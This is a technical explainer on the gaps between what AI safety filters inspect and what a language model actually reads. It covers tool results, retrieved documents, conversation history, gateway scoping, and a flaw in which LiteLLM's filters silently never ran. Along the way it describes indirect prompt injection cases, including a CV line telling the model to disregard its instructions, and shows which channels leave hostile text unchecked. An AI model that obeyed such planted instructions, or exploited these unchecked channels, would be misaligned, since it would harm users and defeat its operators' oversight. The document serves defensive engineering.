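# Gaps between what a safety filter inspects and what the model reads

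## How a prompt is assembled and where the filter sits

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, coded as numbers) and predicts what comes next. Companies that build products on these models usually also run a safety filter, which vendors often call a guardrail. This separate program checks text for harmful requests, manipulation or private data, and can flag, alter or block what it finds. It can check only the text that the surrounding software sends it.

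The text a filter inspects is often a small part of what the model reads. When someone types a question of a sentence or two into a shop's support chat, the model also receives the shop's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, passages from the help pages, descriptions of the software functions it may use, and whatever those functions have returned. If the application gives the filter only the typed question, the rest reaches the model unchecked, and the company can miss most of the hostile text that arrives even if its filter is accurate.

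A coverage gap occurs when the model's input includes content that the filter never received in the same form. In a detection failure, the filter received the content but misjudged it. Retraining the filter can fix a detection failure but not a coverage gap, which comes from how engineers have connected the filter to the application.

### From request to token sequence

When the customer presses "send", the application retrieves its stored instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier messages. It may also search a document store for relevant passages, and it attaches a list of tools, which are functions that the model can call and the application runs. Each route into the model's context is a channel, and a deployment's channels together make up its input surface.

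At this stage, each message is usually still a separate entry with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and a content field. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running models, describes how software flattens these entries before they reach the model. A chat template, supplied with the model, joins them into one string and inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins. A tokenizer then turns the string into numbers. The model continues the resulting sequence, called the rendered prompt.

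Templates differ even between close relatives. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, yet one brackets the user's messages between a pair of instruction markers and the other puts a role label in front of every turn. The same conversation therefore yields two different strings, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make either model drastically worse. A filter that receives the conversation as a list of messages is already looking at something other than the model's input, although the words are usually the same. (Its tokenizer may also cut those words up differently.)

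The template normally ends the rendered prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. An application can also write the first words of the answer and have the model continue from there. Text under the assistant's label may therefore come from the application, or from anyone whose words the application put there, rather than the model.

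Tools add text to the prompt that few people would think of as part of a conversation. A tool definition consists of the tool's name, a description and the format of its arguments, and the model reads it before deciding whether to call the tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use* explains that a developer can pass in an ordinary Python function, and the library will build the definition from the function's name, its arguments and the explanatory comment at its head. The library leaves out the function's code, so the model reads a comment that a programmer wrote for colleagues but doesn't see the code that determines what the tool does.

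The model provider assembles part of the prompt out of the developer's view. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists what its API puts at the start of the prompt when a request includes tools, in this order: a sentence announcing the tools, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt, and the tool configuration. The developer wrote only some of this text. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which resells Anthropic's models, notes in *Anthropic Claude tool use* that the system may also add a small number of unbilled tokens to requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is no reason to think this material is hostile, but a developer who logs the outgoing request has not logged the rendered prompt.

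One question can also produce several rendered prompts. To use a tool, the model writes a request for a call, and the application runs the function, appends the tool result to the history as a string, and renders everything again. A question about a late parcel therefore produces at least two prompts, and the later one contains text that the application did not have when the customer pressed "send". A filter that ran only once, at the start, would not have inspected that text.

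### A support assistant, channel by channel

In an invented example, a retailer's support assistant answers questions about orders and refunds. A customer who has been chatting for a while asks why a refund has not arrived. The assistant searches the help pages, calls a tool that fetches the order record, and then composes its answer. The table shows what the context contains at that moment and in what proportions, leaving out the template's own markers.

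| Channel | Tokens | Share | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,200 | 7.0% | The retailer's developers |
| Tool definitions | 2,500 | 14.5% | The developers, and the suppliers of any outside tools |
| Conversation history | 6,000 | 34.8% | The customer and the model, plus anyone whose text an earlier turn quoted |
| User's message | 40 | 0.2% | The customer |
| Retrieved documents | 4,500 | 26.1% | Help-page staff, and the public if the store holds reviews or forum posts |
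| Tool result | 3,000 | 17.4% | Whoever can fill in a field of the order record, such as a seller or courier |
| Total | 17,240 | 100% | |

A filter that reads only the user's message reads 40 of the prompt's 17,240 tokens, or 0.23%. If the application also sends the filter the retrieved documents and the tool result, it reads about 44%.

Token counts are a poor guide to danger. The retailer's system prompt is thirty times as long as the customer's question but much less likely to contain an attack. The right-hand column matters more, because the retailer controls who edits its system prompt but may not know who typed the delivery note in an order record, and the model reads both.

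### Indirect prompt injection

Models do not reliably treat text from strangers as material to work on and may follow instructions in it, which makes such text matter more. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the model's user or developer plants instructions in material the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's software delivers the line to the model.

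That title compares prompt injection to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine can never run the data as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens and the model performs the same operation on all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a similarly complete fix.

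Developers train models to give some sources precedence over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a chain of command in which instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority. This training can make a planted instruction less likely to work. In David C's view, however, it adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and designers should plan for cases where it fails.

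Planted text can also be in a link. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site. The page is harmless, but the part of the link after the hash sign contains an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. Browsers don't send that part to the site, and most people don't look at it, but the summarising tool copies the whole link into the prompt. A team that had listed "the article" as its only outside channel would have missed the link.

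In the support assistant, the customer is the likely victim of an injected instruction. A filter on the chat box inspects only the customer's 40 tokens, so the attacker's text reaches the model unchecked.

### Kinds of filter

The simplest filters match patterns. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes word filters, which block exact matches to a list, and regular expressions, which match strings of a certain shape, such as account numbers. These filters are fast and predictable. They catch fixed formats far better than they catch manipulation because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

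A small classifier is a compact neural network trained on labelled examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for example, comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, whereas a chat model has billions. It takes a string and returns "benign" or "malicious". It accepts at most 512 tokens at once, a limit called the inspection window. The classifier judges text by its resemblance to the training examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a conventional safety classifier is not given the written policy behind its labels and has to infer the rule from thousands of examples. Changing the rule requires retraining the classifier.

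With that announcement, OpenAI released an alternative: a language model, in two sizes, that receives a written policy together with the content and reasons about whether the content breaches the policy. A developer can change the policy by editing a paragraph. This approach takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI combines the two methods in its own products for topics such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on those topics, and the reasoning model reviews only that content. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

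A cascade of this kind saves a good deal of money but makes the reasoning model, which is the better filter, dependent on the small classifier. The reasoning model never receives text that the classifier passes, so a detection failure by the classifier becomes a coverage gap for the reasoning model.

Researchers have also tried to detect harmful prompts without a separate filter reading the text. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a network of 12.6 million parameters on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, taken at the last token of each prompt. Such a probe examines the model's internal state rather than text, so it is not a safety filter in the sense used here, but its input comes from whatever the model actually processed. On three public datasets, the probes scored between 82.7% and 99.1% on F1, a measure that combines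 the share of harmful items a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The evidence on coverage is weaker than these scores suggest. The highest score comes from the non-adversarial part of its dataset, and the experiments classified prompts from safety datasets, not one hostile line inside 17,000 tokens of order records and help pages.

### Where filters attach

Where a developer attaches one of these filters determines what it can read. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places in NeMo Guardrails, the company's library for adding filters to applications. Input rails check what the user typed, retrieval rails check documents, dialog rails steer the conversation, execution rails check tool calls and their results, and output rails check the reply. NVIDIA says input and output rails are the most common. If the support assistant had only those two, they would check the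 user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the documents or order records retrieved in between.

A filter's placement includes when it runs. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, input rails run when the user's input arrives and retrieval rails run after the search finishes, so an input rail runs before most of the outside text has been retrieved from the database.

Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four intervention points for its Foundry platform: user input, tool call, tool response and output. As of June 2026, the two tool points were available only for agents (systems in which a model takes a series of actions with tools) and still in preview. Whether a point is covered also depends on the check. At the user-input point, Microsoft's Prompt Shields feature looks for both the user's own attempts to override the system and instructions hidden in third-party content. At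 the tool-response point, it looks only for hidden instructions.

A filter can run inside the call to the model or separately from it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* documents both arrangements. One endpoint runs the user's messages through the input rails, generates a reply and runs that reply through the output rails. Another only runs checks, and developers can send it retrieved passages or tool results. The first endpoint is easier to adopt, but checking retrieved passages and tool results takes extra calls that developers have to remember to add.

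Developers sometimes narrow a filter's coverage deliberately. AWS tells developers of conversational and document-search applications that they might need to evaluate only the user's input, not system instructions, search results or conversation history, and it lets them mark the part to check. One reason to do this is to avoid false alarms. A system prompt that forbids talk of weapons contains the word "weapons" and may set off the filter on every request. Checking also takes time. Khatri and colleagues express the delay as the sum of the running times of the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus two network trips. They cite measurements for guard models ranging from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn. At the upper end, few product teams will want to add checks on every document.

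An output filter may partly make up for these gaps, because it reads the reply whatever caused it. Khatri and colleagues object that by then the attack has already succeeded. That seems too strong for a plain chatbot, because a blocked reply harms nobody, but it holds much better for an assistant with tools. If a planted instruction leads the model to issue a refund, the money may be gone before there is a final reply to inspect.

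### Separating coverage from detection

A simple formula shows how much each fault costs:

R = Σ p·c·d

The sum is over channels. For each channel, p is the share of all hostile text that arrives through it, c is the fraction of that text the filter receives, and d is the fraction of the received text the filter catches. R is the share of all hostile text the filter catches. A coverage gap lowers c, and a detection failure lowers d.

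Suppose a filter reads only the user's message and catches 95% of the hostile text in it, and 20% of all hostile text arrives in that message. Then R = 0.20 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the filter catches 19% of all hostile text, though its vendor can truthfully advertise 95%. A perfect filter in the same position would catch 20%.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that retrieved documents carry another 50% of the hostile text and tool results carry the remaining 30%. If the filter also inspects the documents and catches 70% of the hostile text there, R rises from 19% to 54%. Inspecting the tool results as well, at the same catch rate, raises R to 75%. Even with mediocre accuracy on the new channels, covering them adds 56 percentage points, whereas perfecting the filter on the chat box would add only one.

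According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the larger version of its classifier catches 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%, when each is set to flag 1% of harmless texts by mistake. This large difference of nearly nine points changes R by less than two points on a channel that carries a fifth of the hostile text, assuming Meta's rates hold in the application.

That assumption is unreliable, so d needs a separate value for each channel. A classifier that does well on chat messages may do worse on a database record or a long contract, and Meta itself recommends further training on data from the application. Results also vary with the test set. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger reasoning model has an F1 score of 82.9% on one public collection and 79.3% on another. Deliberate evasion can reduce detection far more than a change of dataset.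 Khatri and colleagues cite work in which texts with altered characters got past commercial filters up to 100% of the time. If the filter received the same altered text as the model, that is a detection failure, and wider coverage would not have helped.

Of the three quantities, p is the hardest to know. A filter's logs record only what it caught in the channels it reads, so an operator who estimates p from them will conclude that attacks come through the chat box. The formula also assumes that each hostile text arrives whole through one channel, which is false if an attacker splits an instruction across several. Attackers who learn that the filter reads only the chat box also have a reason to use other channels, which changes p. If the chat box's share of hostile text falls from 20% to 5%, a filter that still catches 95% of the hostile text it reads will catch less than 5% of the total.

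## Request fields that filters skip

Vendors document some coverage gaps as normal behaviour. Even when a developer follows the manual exactly and the filter works as advertised, the filter can skip a third of the prompt.

### Amazon's list of unread fields

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models, and Bedrock Guardrails is its safety filter. An application can hold a conversation with a Bedrock model through the Converse API. To add the filter, the developer puts a guardrail's identifier and version in the request's guardrailConfig field. AWS then checks the request before the model runs and the response afterwards.

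It doesn't check all of either. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns developers who use tools that the guardrail skips some fields, and lists them:

| Content | Where it travels | Does the guardrail evaluate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | Tool-result blocks inside the messages | No |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions and argument formats in the tool configuration | No |
| Tool arguments that the model writes | Tool-use blocks in the response | No |
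| Input prompts, system prompts, model responses | Text blocks and guardContent blocks | Yes |

The exclusions apply to every check a guardrail can run, including prompt attack detection, word filters and the sensitive-information filter, so turning on more checks doesn't protect these fields. In the retailer's support assistant, the order record comes back as a tool result. If a courier has typed an instruction to the model into the delivery note, the attack detector never receives it. The sensitive-information filter doesn't receive a phone number in the record either. It can check the number if the model repeats it in its answer, because AWS checks response text, but not if the model passes it to another tool as an argument.

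Whether the guardrail checks a piece of text depends on the request field that carries it, regardless of its author or content. Suppose the support assistant's own code searches the help pages and pastes the passages into the user's message. The guardrail evaluates them because they arrive as text. If the model calls a search tool instead, the same passages arrive as a tool result and the guardrail skips them. Using the invented token counts from earlier, and assuming that the conversation history is all text, the guardrail reads 61% of the prompt in the first design and 35% in the second. A team that turns its search function into a tool therefore loses coverage of those passages even if it doesn't change the filter's settings.

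AWS writes in a security blog post, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, that guardrails "cover what the model sees" and that the exposure is outside the model, where agents call tools and fetch data. It warns that outside content can influence an agent before the model-level guardrail evaluates it, which suggests that the guardrail will eventually evaluate it. But the model receives a tool result as soon as the application sends it back, and according to the Converse API's own list, the guardrail skips it even then.

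### Marking text with guardContent

Developers can narrow the check further by wrapping text in a guardContent block. In one of AWS's examples, a user asks for two pop songs, gets them, and then asks for two heavy metal songs. The developer wraps only the last request, so the guardrail ignores the earlier exchange. In another, the developer wraps a sentence asking for heavy metal but not the sentence telling the model to answer only with a list of songs. AWS's sample response shows 39 of the 72 characters as guarded.

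AWS describes four combinations of marked and unmarked system prompts and messages, which reduce to two independent rules. The guardrail checks only marked text in the system prompt. It also checks only marked text in the messages, unless none is marked, in which case it checks everything in them. The table applies these rules to the support assistant, with the help pages sent as text.

| What the retailer marks | Read in the system prompt | Read in the messages | Tokens read | Share of prompt |
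|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | All text | 10,540 | 61.1% |
| The system prompt | Marked text | All text | 11,740 | 68.1% |
| The customer's question | Nothing | Marked text | 40 | 0.2% |
| Both | Marked text | Marked text | 1,240 | 7.2% |

AWS writes "everything" where the table has "all text". Tool results are also sent inside the messages, so if the list of skipped fields is right, "everything" must mean only the text. No combination covers the 5,500 tokens of tool definitions and tool results, so coverage is at most 68.1%.

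The filter skips the system prompt unless it is marked, but it checks the messages in full if nothing in them is marked. Once any block in the messages is marked, the filter checks only the marked blocks. For example, one developer might mark the customer's question to save time, and months later a colleague might add retrieved documents to the same message without marking them. The filter would skip those documents from the start, without raising an error.

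Testing the guardrail by hand may not reveal this gap. AWS offers selective checking through its software development kit but not in the management console, which includes the playground where developers try out prompts. Someone who pastes a hostile document into the playground is testing the guardrail without marks, so it may block text there that the application never sends to it.

### Where Amazon's documentation conflicts

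AWS lists system prompts among the content that a guardrail evaluates. Further down the same page, it says that the guardrail doesn't assess a system prompt without a guardContent field, and the four combinations are consistent with this. Most likely, the list covers what a guardrail can evaluate, while the later passages cover when it does so. In any case, developers should assume that the guardrail doesn't check a system prompt without that field.

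Skipping the system prompt poses little risk if the retailer's staff wrote all of it. But some applications insert details about each customer, such as a display name, saved preferences or notes from an earlier session. Customers can then add their own text to a prompt that the retailer wrongly believes the guardrail is checking.

The second conflict concerns unmarked text in the messages. Under the heading "Important", AWS warns that once any message contains a guardContent block, the guardrail skips all other content. A little later, it says the guardrail may still evaluate content outside such a block, depending on its policies. AWS's example uses contextual grounding, which checks whether the model's answer agrees with its source material. The developer labels one block as the source and another as the question, and leaves a line of background information unmarked. The grounding check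 reads only the two blocks, but a word filter that blocks the word "background" still reads the unmarked line.

Blocks with a grounding label may follow a different rule from plain ones, but AWS doesn't draw that distinction. Its sample response can't settle the question because the only check that ran was for a forbidden topic. The interface description, as reproduced in the source code of botocraft, an independent Python library, gives a third version, in which the guardrail operates only on "those messages" that contain guardContent blocks. That could mean each whole message, not just the marked part.

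A retailer that turns on contextual grounding has to label the source and the question. Under the stricter wording, those labels would stop the attack detector from reading the rest of the conversation. Under the looser wording, the other checks still run, and the main risk is that a word in the retailer's own background material blocks harmless requests. Until a developer has tested this, it is safer to assume that an attack filter does not read unmarked text. All these passages come from the edition of the page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, where AWS cautions that services may vary by region, so developers elsewhere have a further reason to test.

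### Code that selects text for the filter

AWS's remedy for the skipped fields is ApplyGuardrail, a separate call that runs a guardrail on any text a developer sends it. Sample code in the AWS blog post makes this call before the agent starts, before each tool call and after each tool result. This covers much of what guardrailConfig leaves out, but the sample code also checks only selected text.

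AWS describes the first checkpoint as covering user input and data from other agents, tool servers and document pipelines, but its sample code checks only the text blocks in the most recent user message. The second checkpoint examines a tool argument only if it is a plain string, so it misses text inside a list or a nested object. The third joins the text blocks of a tool result and checks them under the guardrail's output policies, so any check the developer has enabled only for input won't run on them. AWS presumably expects developers to adapt the sample, but a team that copies it unchanged would filter less than AWS describes.

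### What a gateway passes on

Companies that use several models often send all their requests through a gateway, a program that sits between the applications and the model providers. Attaching filters to the gateway is convenient because one configuration covers many applications. However, the gateway then determines which parts of a request the filter receives.

The open-source gateway agentgateway shows how that decision can change between versions. Version 1.5 introduced a setting called scope, with four possible values: the system prompt, messages, tool output (results) and tool input (arguments). According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, tool content was opt-in, and at first only the pattern-matching filter supported the setting. In agentgateway's documentation for the released version, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* lists the system prompt and ordinary message text as the default for requests.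 By then, Bedrock Guardrails was one of two filter types that could read tool content if the operator asked for it.

In the version still in development, a request filter also reads tool results by default, according to the agentgateway documentation page on Bedrock. agentgateway's *About guardrails* adds that five filter types now accept the scope setting and that tool arguments remain outside the default. The notes for version 1.6 list several changed defaults, but not the addition of tool results.

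With the same configuration file, the filter can therefore skip tool results in one version and check them in another. The change is an improvement, but an operator who upgrades may first notice slower replies and unfamiliar false alarms. An operator who runs the released version but reads the newer documentation is worse off, because they believe the filter checks tool results when it doesn't.

The wider default also means that a guardrail's coverage can depend on how it is attached. A retailer that attaches its Bedrock guardrail through guardrailConfig can't have it check tool results at all, but the same guardrail checks them by default when attached through the development version of agentgateway. In the earlier formula, c for tool results goes from 0 to 1.

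The scope setting has the same problem as guardContent, because setting it replaces the default instead of adding to it. An operator who lists only tool arguments, to have them checked, stops the filter from reading the system prompt, messages and tool results. agentgateway warns about this and shows all four values written out. None of them covers tool definitions, so the filter doesn't read the support assistant's 2,500 tokens of definitions whatever the operator chooses.

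Some requests skip the filters altogether. agentgateway runs filters only on routes that it recognises as carrying a model conversation, so "passthrough" traffic, which it forwards without interpreting, gets none. Before version 1.6, it recognised a standard address by its ending, so a company could add a customer's or department's name as a prefix. Now the address must match exactly, or the gateway forwards the request as passthrough. The release notes describe the resulting loss of format conversion and how to declare the prefix. If the table of route types also applies to this edition of the gateway, these requests lose every filter too. That loss would be more serious and easier to miss, because the model may still answer.

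Before version 1.5, agentgateway could also skip filters that an operator had defined in a general policy and attached to a model's backend. If the backend had any AI setting of its own, even one unrelated to safety, agentgateway discarded the whole policy. Since 1.5, it merges the policy with the backend's own settings.

### What reaches an outside filter

The gateway has to repackage a request before sending it to another company's filter. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, offers a filter that agentgateway can call before and after each model call. The filter checks for personal data and for secrets such as passwords and access keys, but not for manipulation. It normally replaces what it finds with a placeholder so that the request can continue.

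Fiddler's *AgentGateway Guardrails* explains that agentgateway sends Fiddler only the role and content of each message, after removing the tool calls, the name field and everything else. If the support assistant's model writes a customer's address into a call to a courier's tool, the address is in the tool-call field, so a filter built to find addresses never receives it. Better detection by Fiddler wouldn't help, and the operator can't change what is sent, because agentgateway fixes the content it sends to filters of this type. It is less certain whether tool results reach the filter. In the widely used OpenAI message format, a tool result is a message with a role and content, but the only scope agentgateway accepts for such a filter on requests is the system prompt and messages, which seems to exclude tool results.

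A misspelling in the settings can narrow the check further. Operators can name the checks to run on a given route, and if they misspell one of two names, Fiddler runs only the other check. The only sign of the error is a warning in the server logs. For example, if an operator misspells "secrets", the filter still redacts email addresses, so it appears to work, but it doesn't check for secrets.

### A filter that never ran

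LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is another gateway, which gives applications one interface to many providers' models. It too stands between the request and the filter. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes the input to a developer's own filter as "everything LiteLLM pulled out of this call". This extraction step failed completely in CVE-2026-12797, a flaw disclosed in June 2026.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* locates the flaw in the Completions Interface, the part of LiteLLM that receives ordinary chat requests. Red Hat explains that administrators believed their blocklist and content-safety checks were active, but no input validation ran. Eric-c (2026), who reported the flaw, traces it in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)* to two filter components: one that blocks banned keywords and one that sends text to Microsoft's Azure Content Safety service. Each component checked a label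 for the type of call and continued only if the label matched the one it expected. LiteLLM gave normal chat requests a slightly different label, so the comparison failed every time and both components stopped before checking any text.

The public descriptions of the flaw can mislead in two ways. VulDB's *BerriAI litellm up to 1.82.5* and other databases use a standard summary that attributes the flaw to "manipulation" of the prompt. An administrator could conclude that only specially crafted requests got through, but according to Eric-c, the filters skipped every ordinary request. Red Hat's wording suggests that all of LiteLLM's input checks were off, while Eric-c names only two components.

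Severity ratings for the flaw vary. Red Hat gives it a preliminary score of 4.3 out of 10 and describes it as a problem of confidence in controls that doesn't let attackers run code or steal data. VulDB's base score is 6.3. *CVE-2026-12797* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source software flaws, lists a score of 2.1 on a newer version of the scale. Such scores mainly reflect what an attacker gains over the vulnerable system itself, so they are a poor measure of what a company loses when its safety filter is off. That loss depends on how much the company relied on the filter. If the keyword filter was the only one on that route, it caught none of the hostile text, and a better word list would not have helped.

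It is unclear whether BerriAI has fixed the flaw. All the databases list versions up to 1.82.5 as affected. PT Security's *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026) advises updating to 1.82.6 or later. VulDB, however, lists no known countermeasure and suggests replacing the product, and OSV gives a last affected version but no corrected one. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797 litellm* (2026), a bug record last changed on 23 June, the status is still "new" and the field for a fixed version is blank. PT Security may have inferred its advice from the range of affected versions, since 1.82.6 is the next number after the last version known to be faulty. An administrator who has updated should check that a banned word now gets blocked.

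This kind of flaw can go unnoticed for a long time because a filter that never runs leaves the same empty log as one that finds nothing. Since version 1.6, agentgateway has made an entry available for every filter that ran, including those that let the content through, so an operator can at least see when entries are missing.

### Reasons for skipping fields

Developers and vendors sometimes leave text out on purpose. Speakeasy sells an agent filter that can read prompts, assistant messages, tool calls and tool responses, but it recommends a narrow scope because that cuts the cost of the judging model and removes the traffic most likely to cause false alarms.

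Delays from safety checks add up quickly in an agent. agentgateway estimates that a pattern-matching check takes less than a millisecond and an external moderation service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. If an agent makes ten tool calls, checking the arguments and result of each separately requires twenty checks. Run one after another, these add less than 0.02 seconds with pattern matching, or one to four seconds with external moderation. A four-second delay is long for a customer waiting in a chat window but hardly noticeable in an overnight job.

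False alarms accumulate too. Meta reported its classifier's results at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. At that rate, if errors are independent, twenty checks per task will produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless tasks. The rate on tool content could well be higher, because a tool definition is supposed to tell the model what to do, and a sentence such as "always call this function before answering" looks much like an injected instruction. Help pages and company policies are also full of commands.

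Altering tool arguments is also risky because they usually travel as JSON, a structured text format that a misplaced quotation mark can make unreadable. agentgateway warns that masking part of an argument may leave the provider unable to parse it. It recommends masking tool results instead, or writing a pattern that matches only the sensitive value. This is a good reason to be careful about rewriting arguments, but a filter can still read them and block the request.

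Filters may also be bad at judging this material. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, argues that developers have trained most guardrail models on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on its inner workings. In its tests, some open-source models showed promise at detecting prompt injection, but critical gaps remained in protecting function calls. Sending tool arguments to such a filter would raise c to 1 for that channel, but d would stay low, so the company would get delays and false alarms without much protection.

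The case for skipping varies by field and is strongest for a fixed system prompt, which the company wrote itself. Tool definitions also change rarely, so a company could check each one when it is added or altered, without making customers wait. Checking tool results brings delay and false alarms with every call, but outsiders can write to these fields. These drawbacks are a much better reason to choose a fast filter, or to check only the tools that return outsiders' text, than to skip all tool results by default.

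An operator worried about false alarms can measure them first. agentgateway has an audit mode in which a filter records what it would have flagged but lets the content through unchanged. The operator still pays for the checks and waits for them, but after a few weeks they have a false-alarm rate based on the company's own tool results instead of a vendor's test set.

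## Earlier turns and retrieved documents

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a chat application sends it the whole conversation each time the user writes. Many filters check only the newest message. In the retailer's support assistant, such a filter skips the 6,000 tokens of earlier conversation that the model reads with the question.

### The newest message as the default

Microsoft's guidance on formatting prompts for the classic version of its Foundry portal describes this behaviour for Chat Completions, an interface that takes a list of messages, each with a role. By default, the safety system checks the latest "user" content for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the developer has turned on Prompt Shields, it also checks that text for attempts to override the system. These checks leave out the user's earlier messages, the model's replies and the system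 prompt.

Microsoft marks this guidance as applying only to the classic portal and offers no version for the new one. The closest successors are its guardrails overview and a newer page on Prompt Shields. In the overview, Microsoft defines user input as "the prompt sent to a model or agent", which could mean the newest message or the entire list of messages. It also warns that an application's design might affect filtering. A team on the new portal can't tell from these pages whether the filter reads the history, so the team has to test this itself.

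Kong sells a gateway with a plugin that passes requests to Model Armor, Google Cloud's safety filter. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* says the plugin sends only the last chat message by default and recommends keeping that setting "for highest accuracy". Kong released the plugin in October 2025, and its change log through April 2026 lists no change to the default. Google's filter doesn't impose this limit. Agentgateway, which can connect to the same filter, sends it the system prompt, message text and tool results by default.

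Kong describes the default in one place as the last chat message and in another as the last user message. These can differ when an assistant uses tools. After the support assistant fetches an order record, the record is the last message and the customer's question is further back. A filter that checks the last message would check the record, while one that checks the last user message would check the question again and miss the record. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, has an optional latest-message mode that searches back for the last user message containing text or an image, so it skips tool results.

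Other products make similar choices. The open-source gateway Apache APISIX has a prompt filter that by default checks only the last message, and only messages from the user. LangChain, a library for building agents, offers an Azure moderation component that screens the last human message before the agent runs and the last AI message afterwards. Operators can often have more of the conversation checked. APISIX has a setting to check the full history, and Kong's *Block request and response content using Azure Content Safety* gives an example for a different plugin in which the filter receives all the content joined together.

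A filter may also receive the whole conversation but check only the last message. abhisekmazumdar's bug report *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* describes two such filters in the AI module of Drupal, a system for running websites. One matches patterns and the other restricts topics. A developer who logged what the application sent to these filters would see the whole conversation and could wrongly conclude that they had checked all of it.

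### Meaning that depends on earlier turns

The Drupal report describes a user who asks something the filter would normally catch and then sends a harmless follow-up. The filter checks only the follow-up and passes it. But if the filter runs on every turn, it has already checked the first message when it arrived. A filter that checks only the latest message can therefore cover everything a user types without ever checking two messages together.

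Suppose the retailer doesn't want its assistant to give advice on electrical wiring and uses a filter to block questions about it. A customer asks whether the shop sells ceiling lights, is told it does, and then asks, "How do I put one up myself?" The filter checks only this last message, which could be about a shelf or a tent, and lets it through. The model has also read the earlier messages about ceiling lights, so it starts explaining the wiring.

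A filter that checks only the latest message misses messages added to the prompt as earlier turns. For example, the retailer might import a conversation from its email service, carry over a summary of last week's chat, or add invented exchanges to show the model the right tone. The model's own replies also go unchecked unless an output filter checked them when the model wrote them.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that performs nearly as well as much larger filters on standard tests. It judges each prompt separately. The researchers inspected some of its mistakes by hand and found that some of the prompts it had wrongly passed were, like the ceiling-light question, harmless alone but harmful in a conversation the classifier had not received.

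Many of the unsafe messages that GLiGuard missed in Aegis 2.0, a public dataset, were short fragments of longer dialogues. Annotators had labelled "Yes, that is the one." and "Are you doing well today?" as unsafe because of the rest of the conversation. GLiGuard also raised false alarms on short messages. It flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, although the datasets label both as safe.

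Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the missed fragments to the test, since nobody could classify them without the surrounding turns. That is a fair defence of the classifier, but an operator who gives a filter only the newest message creates the same conditions in a live product, and retraining won't supply the missing turns. The benchmark counts these errors as detection failures, which lower d in the earlier formula, even though missing context caused them. The analysis is evidence that such errors occur, but it doesn't report how many there were.

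Attackers can exploit references to earlier turns. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) cites CoSafe, a test set in which the harmful request depends on words that refer back to earlier messages. These attacks succeeded between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on the chat model. The chat models had the whole conversation, so a filter that sees only the last message would have less information than they did.

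### Reasons to check less

When a filter checks the whole conversation on every turn, the total text it reads grows quickly. When a customer sends message number k, the filter reads k customer messages and k − 1 replies, which adds up to n² messages over n turns. If each message has 100 tokens, the filter reads 10,000 tokens over ten turns and 40,000 over twenty. A filter that checks only the latest customer message reads 1,000 and 2,000.

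A filter that reads the history can also lock a customer out of the conversation. If a blocked message stays in the history, the next request includes it, and the filter blocks that request too, even if the new question is harmless. When Strands Agents uses Amazon's guardrail, it avoids this by overwriting the blocked input in the history. The customer can then continue, but the model no longer has the original wording.

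Kong warns that combining several messages makes the filter less accurate, but gives no figures. This is plausible for a classifier trained on single messages, because harmless text around a message can change the verdict. But a filter can't judge "How do I put one up myself?" accurately when the information it needs is in an earlier message. Kong's advice makes more sense for a filter that looks for abusive language than for one that has to recognise a forbidden subject.

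LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes three scopes for what the same Amazon filter inspects. By default, LiteLLM sends the entire message history. An experimental mode sends only the latest user message, which avoids blocks caused by older system messages and reduces delay and cost. LiteLLM sensibly raises an error at startup instead of loading a guardrail that combines this mode with its options for scanning tool calls and tool descriptions, because the filter would silently skip those scans.

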